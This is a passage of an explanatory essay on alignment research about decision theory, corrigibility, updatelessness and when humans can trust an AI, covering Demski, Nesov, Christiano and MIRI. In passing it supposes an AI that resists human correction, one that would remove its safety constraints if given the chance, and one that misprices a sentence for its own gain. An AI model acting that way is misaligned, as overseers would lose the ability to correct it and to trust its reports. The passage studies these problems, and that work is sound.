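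Demski hoped that policy alignment would make an AI more corrigible, or willing to accept correction. A value-learning AI that is sure of its plan can treat people's opposition as a mistake and resist it. A policy-aligned AI can be equally sure of its plan and still conclude that people would want it to give way on principle. Because it might also conclude that they wouldn't, Demski suggested giving it a strong initial bias toward believing that people want it to be corrigible, so that it would need a lot of evidence to decide otherwise in a particular case.

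Nesov has described a conflict between corrigibility and updatelessness that arises before any such bias matters. An ordinary optimiser contains its goal, so to make it serve humanity's considered wishes, designers would have to put the content of modern civilisation, including the people, into the goal's definition. A corrigible agent in Nesov's sense contains only a short instruction to work out its goal from the world and then pursue it, which gives it a reason to preserve information about the world. It will never have all of that information, so it always remains somewhat unsure of its goal.

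An agent like this has trouble choosing a policy early. Suppose an AI will build whatever a city's residents want, but hasn't surveyed them yet. Its later self will want parks if the survey favours parks and houses if it favours houses. These two possible later selves have different goals, unlike the selves in a counterfactual mugging, who all want money. If the early self chooses a policy for both, it must use the vague goal it can infer before the survey.

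Nesov thinks of the early self as coordinating a coalition of its possible later selves, which have different goals as well as different beliefs. He suggests a later self could leave the coalition by no longer listening to the less informed self that runs it. This possibility would naturally limit how updateless the agent is. Demski's later proposal for bargaining between hypotheses has a similar structure, in which the fallback is the choice an updating agent would make.

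An AI that has seen the survey can leave the coalition and build parks without making sacrifices for residents who turned out not to exist. The freedom to leave also lets the Friday agent compute a digit of pi and ignore the Monday agent's instruction to pay Omega. An early self that disliked this would want to prevent later selves from leaving, but that could also stop the AI from learning that it had misread the survey. A designer who wants to keep the goal open to correction may therefore have to give up some of the reflective stability that made updatelessness attractive.

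### Whether decision theory should come first

The commenter who saw no special danger in Son of X, apparently Paul Christiano, thought other problems were much more pressing. The main ones were aligned search and aligned induction, which concern how an AI can look for good plans and learn from limited data without working against its designers. He thought these problems were far more likely to be fatal by default, that every major research agenda would need to solve them, and that they looked fairly approachable. He didn't expect progress on decision theory, logical induction or a "thin prior" (one that contains few mathematical facts) to do much to solve them, though he thought a thin prior might help with induction.

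He wanted researchers to begin by clearly stating the shortcomings of a simple design, such as an AI that carries out limited tasks and uses causal decision theory. He thought there was a reasonably good chance that a better understanding of such AIs would make problems like decision theory obsolete.

Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, gives a different reason for the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not to make sure that advanced AIs follow a decision theory. On this view, it is fine if an AI comes to reason well without anyone programming a decision theory into it, provided that the result is safe and its designers can still see the properties that matter for safety. A simple AI that does its job doesn't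 refute this argument, because its designers may not know why it works or when it will stop working.

Another researcher expected the first powerful AIs to be only moderately more capable than people. In that case, direct work on machine learning could make them safe enough, and they could help solve the foundational problems before anyone built something much stronger. The researcher found it plausible, though far from certain, that much stronger systems would require the foundational work.

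Christiano's ordering fits many of the ways a successor can go wrong. Choosing a program that is overrated or has its own aims is a failure of search, and it can harm even an agent that updates on everything. Decision theory becomes more urgent if an AI can bind itself early and permanently. In a commitment race, for example, an AI might make a disastrous promise before anyone has time to consult a wiser successor, and improving its search afterwards wouldn't undo the promise. The importance of this concern depends on how likely such commitments are, which neither side estimates.

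### From trusting oneself to trusting an AI

Demski's reasons for continuing the work in 2024 were mainly about trust. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, an AI that would remove its safety constraints if it got the chance is effectively fighting its designers, who have to prevent it from doing so. Designers should want constraints that the AI would choose to keep, even if they don't plan to let it modify itself. Demski thought the main obstacle was self-trust.

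He hoped that tiling results would apply to other pairs of agents. If the first agent is a human and the second an AI, the results would show when people can justifiably trust the AI. If the first is the AI and the second a human, they would model corrigibility, because the question is whether the AI will leave human decisions alone. He also valued such results as a test of decision theories, and most theories fail that test.

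Demski said that results would have to become much more realistic before engineers could learn anything non-obvious from them, and he knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still working on the problem. Researchers might completely solve the case of an AI with fully specified values trusting its own successor and still learn little about when humans should trust AIs. He wanted to build on open-minded updatelessness to extend the theory to people who are unsure of their own values and beliefs. He suspected, but had not proved, that this would clearly solve corrigibility.

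Demski's 2025 theorem dealt with an updateless agent that trusts itself. In one version of his MATS project description, he likewise starts from self-trust and tells applicants that familiarity with UDT matters more than familiarity with logical induction. In another, he says he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory because he wants to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He now studies agents that do update. One logical inductor represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, a second represents the progress of AI, and he wants to find out when one should trust the other.

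Suppose the human inductor prices the sentence "this program never crashes" at 50 cents and the AI inductor prices it at 90. If the human inductor trusts the AI on such matters, learning the AI's price should move its own close to 90 cents. It might trust the AI because about nine in ten of the sentences the AI priced at 90 cents turned out to be true. That record would be less reassuring if the AI could gain by mispricing one important sentence.

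This model doesn't require the stronger reasoner to keep acting on the weaker one's old odds for a digit of pi, which was the requirement that caused trouble for the Monday agent. A successor that refuses a counterlogical mugging therefore doesn't count as a failure. The difference in ability that worried Garrabrant remains, because the human inductor has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it can't yet check. *what comes with cheap math* (2026) describes the same use of logical induction and presents it as a partial model of when an AI's repeated self-improvement will go well or badly.
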